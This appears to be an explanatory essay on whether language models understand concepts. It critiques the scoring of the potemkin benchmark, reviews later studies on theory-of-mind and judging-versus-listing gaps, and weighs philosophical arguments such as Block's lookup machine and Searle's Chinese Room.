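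Suppose a model answers 100 new questions correctly and writes 100 altered answers that each contain a small error. It accepts all the correct answers but misses 60 of the errors. That makes 60 unexpected verdicts out of 200, or 30%, which the published scale doubles to 0.60. The model would thus score almost the same as the models in the study, despite answering every new question correctly. The doubling makes this worse, because twice a lower bound on a share is not a lower bound on that share.

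A correct answer to a four-option question is also too weak to be a keystone, because a model with no grasp of the concept can pick the right option by luck. Its later failures would then be due to ordinary ignorance.

If the automatic test and the incoherence score both measured how coherent a model's concepts are, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Across the nine models, the two columns in the table have a correlation of about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the data show no sign of the expected positive one. The 0.62 is better read as how often a model's grading conflicts with its own answers, which could be higher or lower than the true potemkin rate.

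### Whether people would do better

The word "potemkin" implies a failure that no person with the same definition would make. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so they had no human error rate to compare with the models' 27% to 40%. They considered whether the tasks might also be too hard for people, but judged from the failures they looked at that this did not appear to be the case. Some of these failures are surprising. GPT-4o, for example, correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would do. But the researchers selected such examples to illustrate mistakes that people would not make, so the examples cannot show how often people would fail the whole set.

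Many of the tasks are harder than naming a side of a triangle. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To give an example of this, a model had to fill a three-by-three payoff table so that it had exactly the required number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in some cases without repeating any number. A student who understands the idea could get this wrong without pencil and paper. The 71% failure rate for generating examples in game theory therefore reflects skill at constructing number puzzles as well as understanding.

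The published constraint for symmetric games is impossible to meet. It requires every number in the table to be different, counting both players' payoffs together. In a symmetric game, however, payoffs depend only on the strategies and not on who plays them, so two players who choose the same strategy must receive the same payoff. Symmetric games account for only 7 of the 224 generated answers, so the mistake has little effect on the overall rate, but a trial with human participants would probably have exposed it.

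The marking may contain errors too. In one editing task from Stanford AIMS Lab's record, John and Alexa each decide whether to dress up for a date, and the model must make the game symmetric. A program marked the game-theory edits. It accepted GPT-4o's answer, which gave both people +3 if they both dress up, +5 if they both dress down and −10 otherwise. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same payoffs except +2 in place of +3, which is also symmetric, but the program marked its answer wrong. The program may have misread the reply, though something else in Gemini's answer could have made it wrong.

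The psychological biases raise a different difficulty because the correct label can be debatable. For the classification task, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority decided. The posts describe real situations and have expert labels, but whether a worried boyfriend is showing "naive cynicism" (assuming that other people are more selfish than oneself) is a matter of interpretation. A two-to-one vote is therefore weak evidence that a model which disagrees has misunderstood. Models misclassified 35% of these cases, their worst result in classification, but psychologists rejected only 16% of the examples of biases that the models wrote, a difference that disputed labels would explain well.

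Doubling the classification rate also assumes that half of the examples are genuine. This holds for literature and game theory, where the researchers used five genuine and five false examples of each concept. For the Reddit posts, the proportion depended on the psychologists' votes, so the chance level may not be 50%.

### Definitions learned by heart

One objection to the theory itself is that people also memorise definitions. Many pupils can recite that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables but still miscount the syllables in a poem, and economics students can define a Nash equilibrium long before they can find one. If so, the definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept but fails to use it might be making the same mistake people do.

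Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. So in a simulation they required a correct definition plus up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more classification questions correctly. They report that the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added questions. They call this a modest gain and conclude that longer keystones do not solve the problem.

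That reading somewhat underrates both the models and the longer keystones. The share more than doubled, and ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that gets each question right 91% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 39% of the time (0.91^10). Even so, after a correct definition and four correct uses, one still could not count on the model to classify the next ten examples without error.

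The objection about memorising therefore weakens the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways no person could, but not the evidence that a correct definition is a poor guide to whether a model can use the concept. A correct definition would be an equally poor guide for a pupil who had memorised it.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they do

All the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. Later work has found similar gaps and looked for their causes. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examines theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want and how this affects what they do. One of its tests, SimpleToM, uses very short stories in which a character does not know something important. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed packet of food that has gone mouldy inside.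 The model has to say whether the shopper knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the packet or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. Each question has two options.

Llama-3.1-8B identified what the character knew 99.4% of the time, but it predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly only 26.2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model must have systematically chosen the wrong option, probably by predicting what someone who knew about the mould would do. Its average over the three kinds of question was 51.5%, which on its own would have looked like guessing and hidden both the near-perfect result and the systematic error.

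The researchers considered whether Llama lacks the ability to reason from a belief to an action, or has the ability but doesn't use it under ordinary conditions. They tested this by giving the model various kinds of help. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its rate of correct behaviour predictions from 28.9% to 63.2%. Llama could already identify that mental state almost every time, so it evidently had relevant information and failed to use it. When the researchers also trained it briefly on a related, answered question, the rate rose to 69.7%.

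The recovery was far from complete and did not extend to every task. Adding an answered example to Llama's prompt raised its score for predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, a test about how people's mental states change over time, the best of the three models scored 42.2% even when given a table of the correct mental states, so the models must have had trouble with the reasoning itself. Saxena and colleagues also point out that an answered example can supply new information, so an improvement does not prove that the model already had the necessary knowledge.

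The gap varied greatly between tests. On SimpleToM, the three models were 21 to 72 percentage points better at identifying mental states than at applying them. On OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether leading models show the same gap.

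### Judging answers and listing them

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) included stronger models and found that the gap in their test narrows and sometimes closes. They gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task the model judged each word separately, and in the other it listed all the words that fit the rule. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, which is 1 when a model picks out every correct word and no others, and falls with each word it misses or wrongly includes.

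| Model | Reasoning first | Judging | Listing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Among the Qwen models, making the model 24 times larger improved both abilities but closed little of the gap. Letting a model write out its reasoning narrowed the gap much more. The model can then check the words one by one before it gives the list, and even GPT-5.1's sizeable gap practically disappeared.

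Chen and colleagues also asked three of the Qwen models to write the rule as a short computer program, then ran the programs on the list. The programs scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Qwen2.5-3B could therefore state the rule almost perfectly, but it scored 0.26 when it had to list the words. Much of that failure was in copying, which has nothing to do with understanding double letters, since 42% of the words it listed were not among the 15 it had been shown. The gap is therefore not the clear potemkin it appears to be. The rule was also in the prompt, so writing the program only required restating it, which is easier than defining a concept from memory.

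Copying does not explain the whole gap. Only 1% of the words the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave were not on the list. When it had to mark every word as fitting or not, instead of selecting some and leaving out others, its score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still below the 0.76 it scored when it judged the words separately. Making many judgments at once seems hard for the model even when each one is easy.

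The results are less encouraging for computer programming. Models read a description of what a program should do and wrote tests for it, each consisting of an input and the expected output. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote tests that accepted only 36% and 44% of correct programs, although both were good at judging whether a given program was correct. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning reduced the gap in F1 for Opus from 0.27 to 0.10. GPT-5.1 showed no improvement. Its gap went from 0.31 to 0.44, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude that reasoning made it worse.

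In a further experiment, the researchers replaced each wrong expected output in tests written by Qwen2.5-14B with the output of a correct program. The share of test sets that accepted a correct solution rose from 21% to 69%, and these sets still rejected about 95% of incorrect programs. The model had chosen useful inputs and then miscalculated the results. A single failure rate for "using the concept" would not have shown that it did the first step well.

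### The lack of results for current models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on models released in 2026. The newest of the 11 models in Stanford AIMS Lab's record are GPT-4.5 preview and o3-mini, both from early 2025. The record lists 98.6% correct answers for o3-mini and 70.7% for GPT-4o, but these figures mix different tasks and are not potemkin rates. The original study did not test o3-mini on the classifying, generating and editing tasks, and the model's score in the record is almost exactly what its low incoherence score implies. Its lead therefore does not show whether it can apply concepts to other people's examples.

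The 2025 rates are probably too high for current models, given how much reasoning helped in the word-list task, but only a new run could show by how much. It should include people, separate the three domains, and test each model with and without reasoning.

A follow-up test could also include the model's own definition in the prompt for each task, much as Saxena and colleagues reminded Llama of a character's beliefs. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tests GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek Flash on documents that give familiar words special meanings, suggests why this would be informative. One contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list and requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of them. Asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that is not on the list, a model answered wrongly without the definition and correctly once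 it could see it. That model could use the definition when it was supplied, whereas GPT-4o already had a correct definition of the ABAB scheme and did not use it. Rerunning GPT-4o's tasks with its definition in the prompt would show whether such a model needs only a reminder.

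## What passing or failing can show about understanding

People who credit language models with understanding and people who deny it often cite the same experiments, but emphasize either the models' successes or their failures. Both conclusions also depend on premises about what understanding is. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

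### The argument from success

The argument that models understand runs as follows.

1. Understanding a subject consists, at least partly, in being able to explain it, apply it, defend right answers about it and correct wrong ones.
2. Some models do all of this on cases that are new to them.
3. No cheaper process, such as recalling a stored answer or exploiting a clue in the question, accounts for their success.
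4. Those models therefore have at least part of what understanding the subject requires.

Because the first premise says "partly", only someone who thinks understanding is entirely a conscious experience has to reject it. The second premise has some support for each ability separately. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question on a law school test that appeared after its training data ended. But no experiment has tested one model on all four tasks on the same subject, so nobody has established the premise for any particular model.

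The third premise is the hardest to defend, because a tester has to think of every simpler process and rule it out. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a case where one was missed. A reasoning test presented a short argument, such as that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose whether "stealing a car is a felony" or "stealing a car is not a felony" fitted the argument. BERT, an early language model from Google, did almost as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the items to remove this clue, BERT's performance fell to about the level of random guessing.

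Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that very large models could find such correlations in any test. No single result can refute this, but it becomes less plausible as the tests become more varied, because a model would need to find a different correlation in each one.

Saying that a model "just" predicts the next token is not enough to show that it lacks understanding. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025), object that people who say this often do not specify which critical capacity the models lack. Models are trained to predict tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), point out that knowing the task reveals little about how a model performs it.

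### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined about the simplest process that could hold a conversation. Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would explain why an egg cooks slowly on a mountain, reject the objection about cold air and predict what happens under a sealed lid, all just by matching text.

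Block used the machine to defend *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

Understanding can mean a set of abilities or well-organised knowledge, and the machine in the example has the abilities, at least for an hour, without the organisation. Anyone who equates understanding with the abilities has to accept that a giant table understands eggs, which few people would. Other accounts require satisfactory internal representations and world models, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may lack understanding on those accounts.

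One reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. If a conversation has 100 turns and each allows only ten sensible continuations, there are 10^100 conversations to store, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A language model with a trillion parameters has to store everything it has learned in 10^12 numbers. Block can answer that his machine only has to be possible in principle, because he wants to show that behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. That is correct, but behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence without guaranteeing it. A long and varied conversation is strong evidence against a lookup table because the table would be impossibly large.

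Another reply is that the intelligence in the conversation is real but belongs to the programmers, who had to think of every sensible answer. A similar argument could be made about language models, which learn from text that people wrote. It is most convincing when a model repeats that text and least convincing when the model solves a problem nobody had solved before.

Block's machine is a poor description of a language model as a whole, because looking up a whole conversation is unrealistic. It can still accurately describe how a model answers a particular benchmark question. Beckmann and Queloz cite research showing that models memorise some of their training text word for word, and MMLU items have been on the web for years.

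### What researchers have found inside models

If the process matters, the direct approach is to examine it through *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz use results from this field to distinguish three kinds of understanding. In *conceptual understanding*, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco". In *state-of-the-world understanding*, it connects concepts to represent facts and tracks changes in them. In *principled understanding*, it has found the rule behind many separate facts.

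Their best example of principled understanding is an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a very small model to add on a circle of 113 numbers, where a sum that passes 112 starts again at 0. For instance, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The researchers gave the model only some of the possible sums, and not the rule. Its accuracy on those sums soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on the others stayed low, so at this stage it was a small version of Block's machine. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

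The researchers found that the model had learned to treat each number as an angle. Adding two numbers then means rotating twice, and a rotation past the full circle returns to the start without any further step. The model combined the angles with formulas taught at school, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The model would have scored 100% on its training examples both when it was remembering the sums and when it was calculating them. Its scores on unseen sums revealed the difference without anyone looking inside the model. Behaviour can therefore distinguish memory from a general method if the tester knows which cases are new, which testers of commercial models rarely do.

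Another small model, Othello-GPT, learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board or the rules. A single move can change the colour of many discs, so the list doesn't directly show the position. The model still chose legal moves, even in games that started with an opening the researchers had kept out of its training. Researchers could work out from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty and, if not, whose disc it held. When they altered this internal record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, which shows that it was using the record to choose its moves.

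These are toy models, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against drawing large conclusions from a game with 64 squares. They describe a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working at the same time in large models. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digit to get 95. In logic problems, researchers have found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd.

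A model can have a mechanism that deserves to be called understanding and still get some simple cases wrong because a cruder mechanism determines its answer. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success in tests cannot show which kind of mechanism produced it. The circular sums suggest a milder conclusion, that carefully chosen tests can rule out some crude mechanisms, though not all.

### The Chinese Room

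In his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with two batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols in one to those in the other. He knows no Chinese. If the rules are good enough, he can hand out replies that a reader outside mistakes for a native speaker's, even though the characters mean nothing to him. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good its answers are.

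Searle's room differs from Block's machine because it need not contain any stored replies. Its rules can be as sophisticated as one likes and could include keeping a record of an Othello board. Evidence of good internal organisation therefore counts against comparing a model to Block's machine but does not affect Searle's argument.

The Chinese Room mainly concerns understanding as conscious experience, since Searle notices that he has no sense of what the characters mean. It also raises the question of how symbols come to be about anything. The two are different, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* observes that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding a language. The encyclopedia describes Searle's wider target as functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role defines it, whatever the mind is made of.

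The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system whose understanding he could not notice, a claim that is hard to refute or test.

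Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot, so that cameras and arms connect its symbols to the world. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols. Critics have also argued that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour alone, but we also rely on knowing that they have brains and bodies like our own. We can't rely on this similarity when we judge a language model.

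Whichever reply to the Chinese room argument one prefers, no test score can settle whether the room understands, because the argument assumes that the room passes every test.

### Tools, agents and world models

Many researchers want to say something more specific than that models do or don't understand. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) credit language models with *instrumental knowledge*, the ability to give suitable and mostly true answers across a wide range of tasks. They contrast it with *worldly knowledge*, which a person has when they answer using a mental model of how things in the world behave.

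Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. Someone who pictures the objects would hardly notice the change of words. They suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases sounded, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones.

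Yildirim and Paul think that language models will mostly acquire partial worldly knowledge, since detailed models of the world take a lot of computation and coarse ones are good enough for most tasks. They regard Othello-GPT as evidence that predicting tokens can lead a model to reconstruct the process that produced those tokens. The evidence from ordinary language was much weaker at the time. In one study, the similarities between colours inside language models correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities that people see. Yildirim and Paul's view is sensible, and one can test it by rewording questions as they did, but a 2023 result for GPT-4 doesn't show how current models would answer.

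Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), reject even this limited attribution. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. In their view, people have the knowledge and use maps, abacuses and language models as tools. Their argument does not depend on the mistakes models make, so better scores would not weaken it.

Goddu and colleagues also deny that prediction can ever amount to causal understanding. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall in the order green, yellow, red can soon predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change them. Goddu and colleagues argue that people acquire the idea of a cause by acting and by watching others act.

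This objection was stronger when models only continued text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt. A model that runs a program, reads the error message, changes one line and runs the program again does more than passively observe. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the model still performs our tasks and has none of its own. The disagreement would then be about whether knowledge requires one's own goals, and none of the tests of explaining, applying or defending an answer measures that.

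### The argument from failure

Most people who doubt that models understand don't rely on thought experiments. They point to failures, and their argument has this form.

1. Someone who understands an idea and has explained it correctly would not fail a simple case of it.
2. Models explain ideas correctly and then fail simple cases of them.
3. Those models therefore do not understand the ideas they explain.

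Good evidence supports the second premise, at least for the models of 2024 and early 2025 in the potemkin experiments. The first premise is weaker. A driver who understands traffic lights can still run a red one after a sleepless night. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, call the underlying knowledge *competence* and its use on a particular occasion *performance*. A failure of performance proves a lack of competence only if nothing else could have caused it.

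The forum essay *critique of some recent philosophy of llms minds* goes further and calls counting models' mistakes a "methodological dead-end". Its reason is that people make mistakes in every kind of reasoning, especially when they are drunk or sleepy, and nobody concludes that they lack the ability. This criticism is right about a bare count, but the pattern of mistakes can reveal a good deal.

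The simplest check is to repeat the question. A model that is right 19 times out of 20 probably has the ability and sometimes makes mistakes, while one that is always wrong probably lacks it or faces a consistent obstacle. The next step is to remove a suspected obstacle, for example by describing a picture in words or by reminding the model of a relevant fact, as Saxena and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-8B. If the model then succeeds, the obstacle explains at least some of its failures.

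The distinction can also be misused to excuse every error as a slip, in which case no result could count against the model. A fair defender of the model names in advance the obstacle they think caused the errors and predicts how much the model will improve without it. If the errors persist after the obstacle is removed, the argument that the model lacks understanding becomes much stronger.

Success can also leave a model's competence in doubt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses the distinction in moral judgement. When a person judges a moral problem well, we usually explain it by their moral understanding, but a model may produce the same judgement by reproducing patterns from its training data.

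### Easy questions and open problems

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google compared what models can do with how reliably they do it in *Humanity’s First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 easy prompts, some with pictures, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

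The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently on all four versions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. These five models succeeded at least once in every family. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families in which a model succeeded at least once and the share in which it succeeded throughout ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

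The figures also show that the same model must sometimes have answered the same prompt both correctly and incorrectly. If each model always gave the same result on a given prompt, a score that rounds to 96% would mean that it failed at most 4.5% of the prompts. Even if every failure fell in a different family, the model would fail at most 4 × 4.5% = 18% of the families and pass at least 82%. The lowest of the five passed 80.5%, so some of its failures came from prompts it could also answer correctly, as one would expect of a slip in performance.

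The exam does not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because its prompts were chosen from known weak spots. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd for such a capable model. People might not get perfect scores either, even though most can do the tasks. Someone who is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97^4).

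Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs may know what counting is but fail to see one of them. Models taking the exam also never have to explain an idea first, so it isn't a direct test of the argument from failure. The results are better evidence that models are unreliable than that they lack concepts.

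The same kind of AI has also made progress on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. They also mention a formal version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Such results rule out several shortcuts. A model could not have memorised a solution that did not exist, it had no answer options to draw clues from, and confident prose does not affect whether a proof passes the checker.

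AI can prove a famous conjecture and still miscount coffee mugs because success is judged differently in the two tasks. A mathematician needs one correct proof, and a checker can discard any number of failed attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one success 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). *Humanity's First Exam*, by contrast, fails a family for a single mistake. The proofs are therefore strong evidence of AI's best performance, and the exam is evidence of how often AI falls short of it.

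When a person can do a difficult task, we confidently infer that they can do an easier one. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that tests designed for people depend on such assumptions about human minds, which may be false for language models. They describe human understanding as based on compact causal models, like Newton's account of the planets, that need little data and work in new situations. They leave open whether language models build something similar or achieve equivalent results with enormous systems of correlations. If models do rely on such correlations, they suggest, it might make sense to call this a new, nonhuman form of understanding rather than a failed attempt at the human one.

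The uneven abilities of current models fit this suggestion well. But AI now helps to solve open problems, which have no large record of solutions. That fits less well with Mitchell and Krakauer's expectation that large statistical models would do best where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge, and human intelligence where knowledge is limited and causal mechanisms are strong. Opinion was evenly divided when they wrote. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

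### One ability or several

To find out whether a model's success in one test predicts its success in another, researchers usually test the same models on several subjects in several formats. If the tests measure knowledge, multiple-choice scores in physics should correlate closely with scores on physics explanations. If they mostly measure skill at a format, multiple-choice scores in physics should correlate more closely with multiple-choice scores in law. The correlations in this table are invented.

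| Scores compared | If the tests measure knowledge | If they measure skill at a format |
|---|---|---|
| Physics by multiple choice and physics by explanation | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Physics by multiple choice and law by multiple choice | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Correlations in real test scores are harder to interpret. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations even between unrelated abilities, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Among the leading models, correlations may be low even between related abilities, because these models all score above 90% on the older tests and the small differences that remain may be chance.

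Unreliable tests also make abilities look more separate than they are. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two tests, on a scale where 1 means no random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

Scores on MMLU-Pro and Explain-Query-Test have a correlation of 0.361. If both tests had a reliability of 0.6, the true correlation would be about 0.60. The low observed correlation is a reason to doubt that the two tests measure the same thing, but it doesn't prove that they measure different abilities.

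A better check is to compare a single model's weaknesses concept by concept. Suppose a model fails to apply 20 concepts out of 100, and also abandons its correct answers about 20 of the 100 when someone objects. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, about four concepts (20% of 20) should show both. If they have a common cause, such as a poor grasp of those concepts, many more should show both. The tester would have to allow for difficulty, since some concepts may be harder in every respect.

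Anyone using this kind of check must also state what they are claiming. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a general framework for assessing understanding that researchers can adapt by varying the questions, answers and explanations. They can then report how often a model succeeds at each of three tasks, such as answering questions about the ideas in a first-year physics course, explaining them and applying them, without having to decide whether it understands physics in general.

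Few benchmarks come with evidence of this quality. For *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of construct validity, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they wanted to measure, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

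For understanding in particular, the necessary data do not appear to exist. The studies of answer flips, wrong answer keys and potemkins used different models and mostly different questions, so nobody can calculate how often the same model fails all three kinds of test on the same concept. A study to collect these data could start with the MMLU items whose answer keys experts have already checked. It would also have to give the tasks to people, because nobody knows how closely the four abilities correlate in people who take the same tests.
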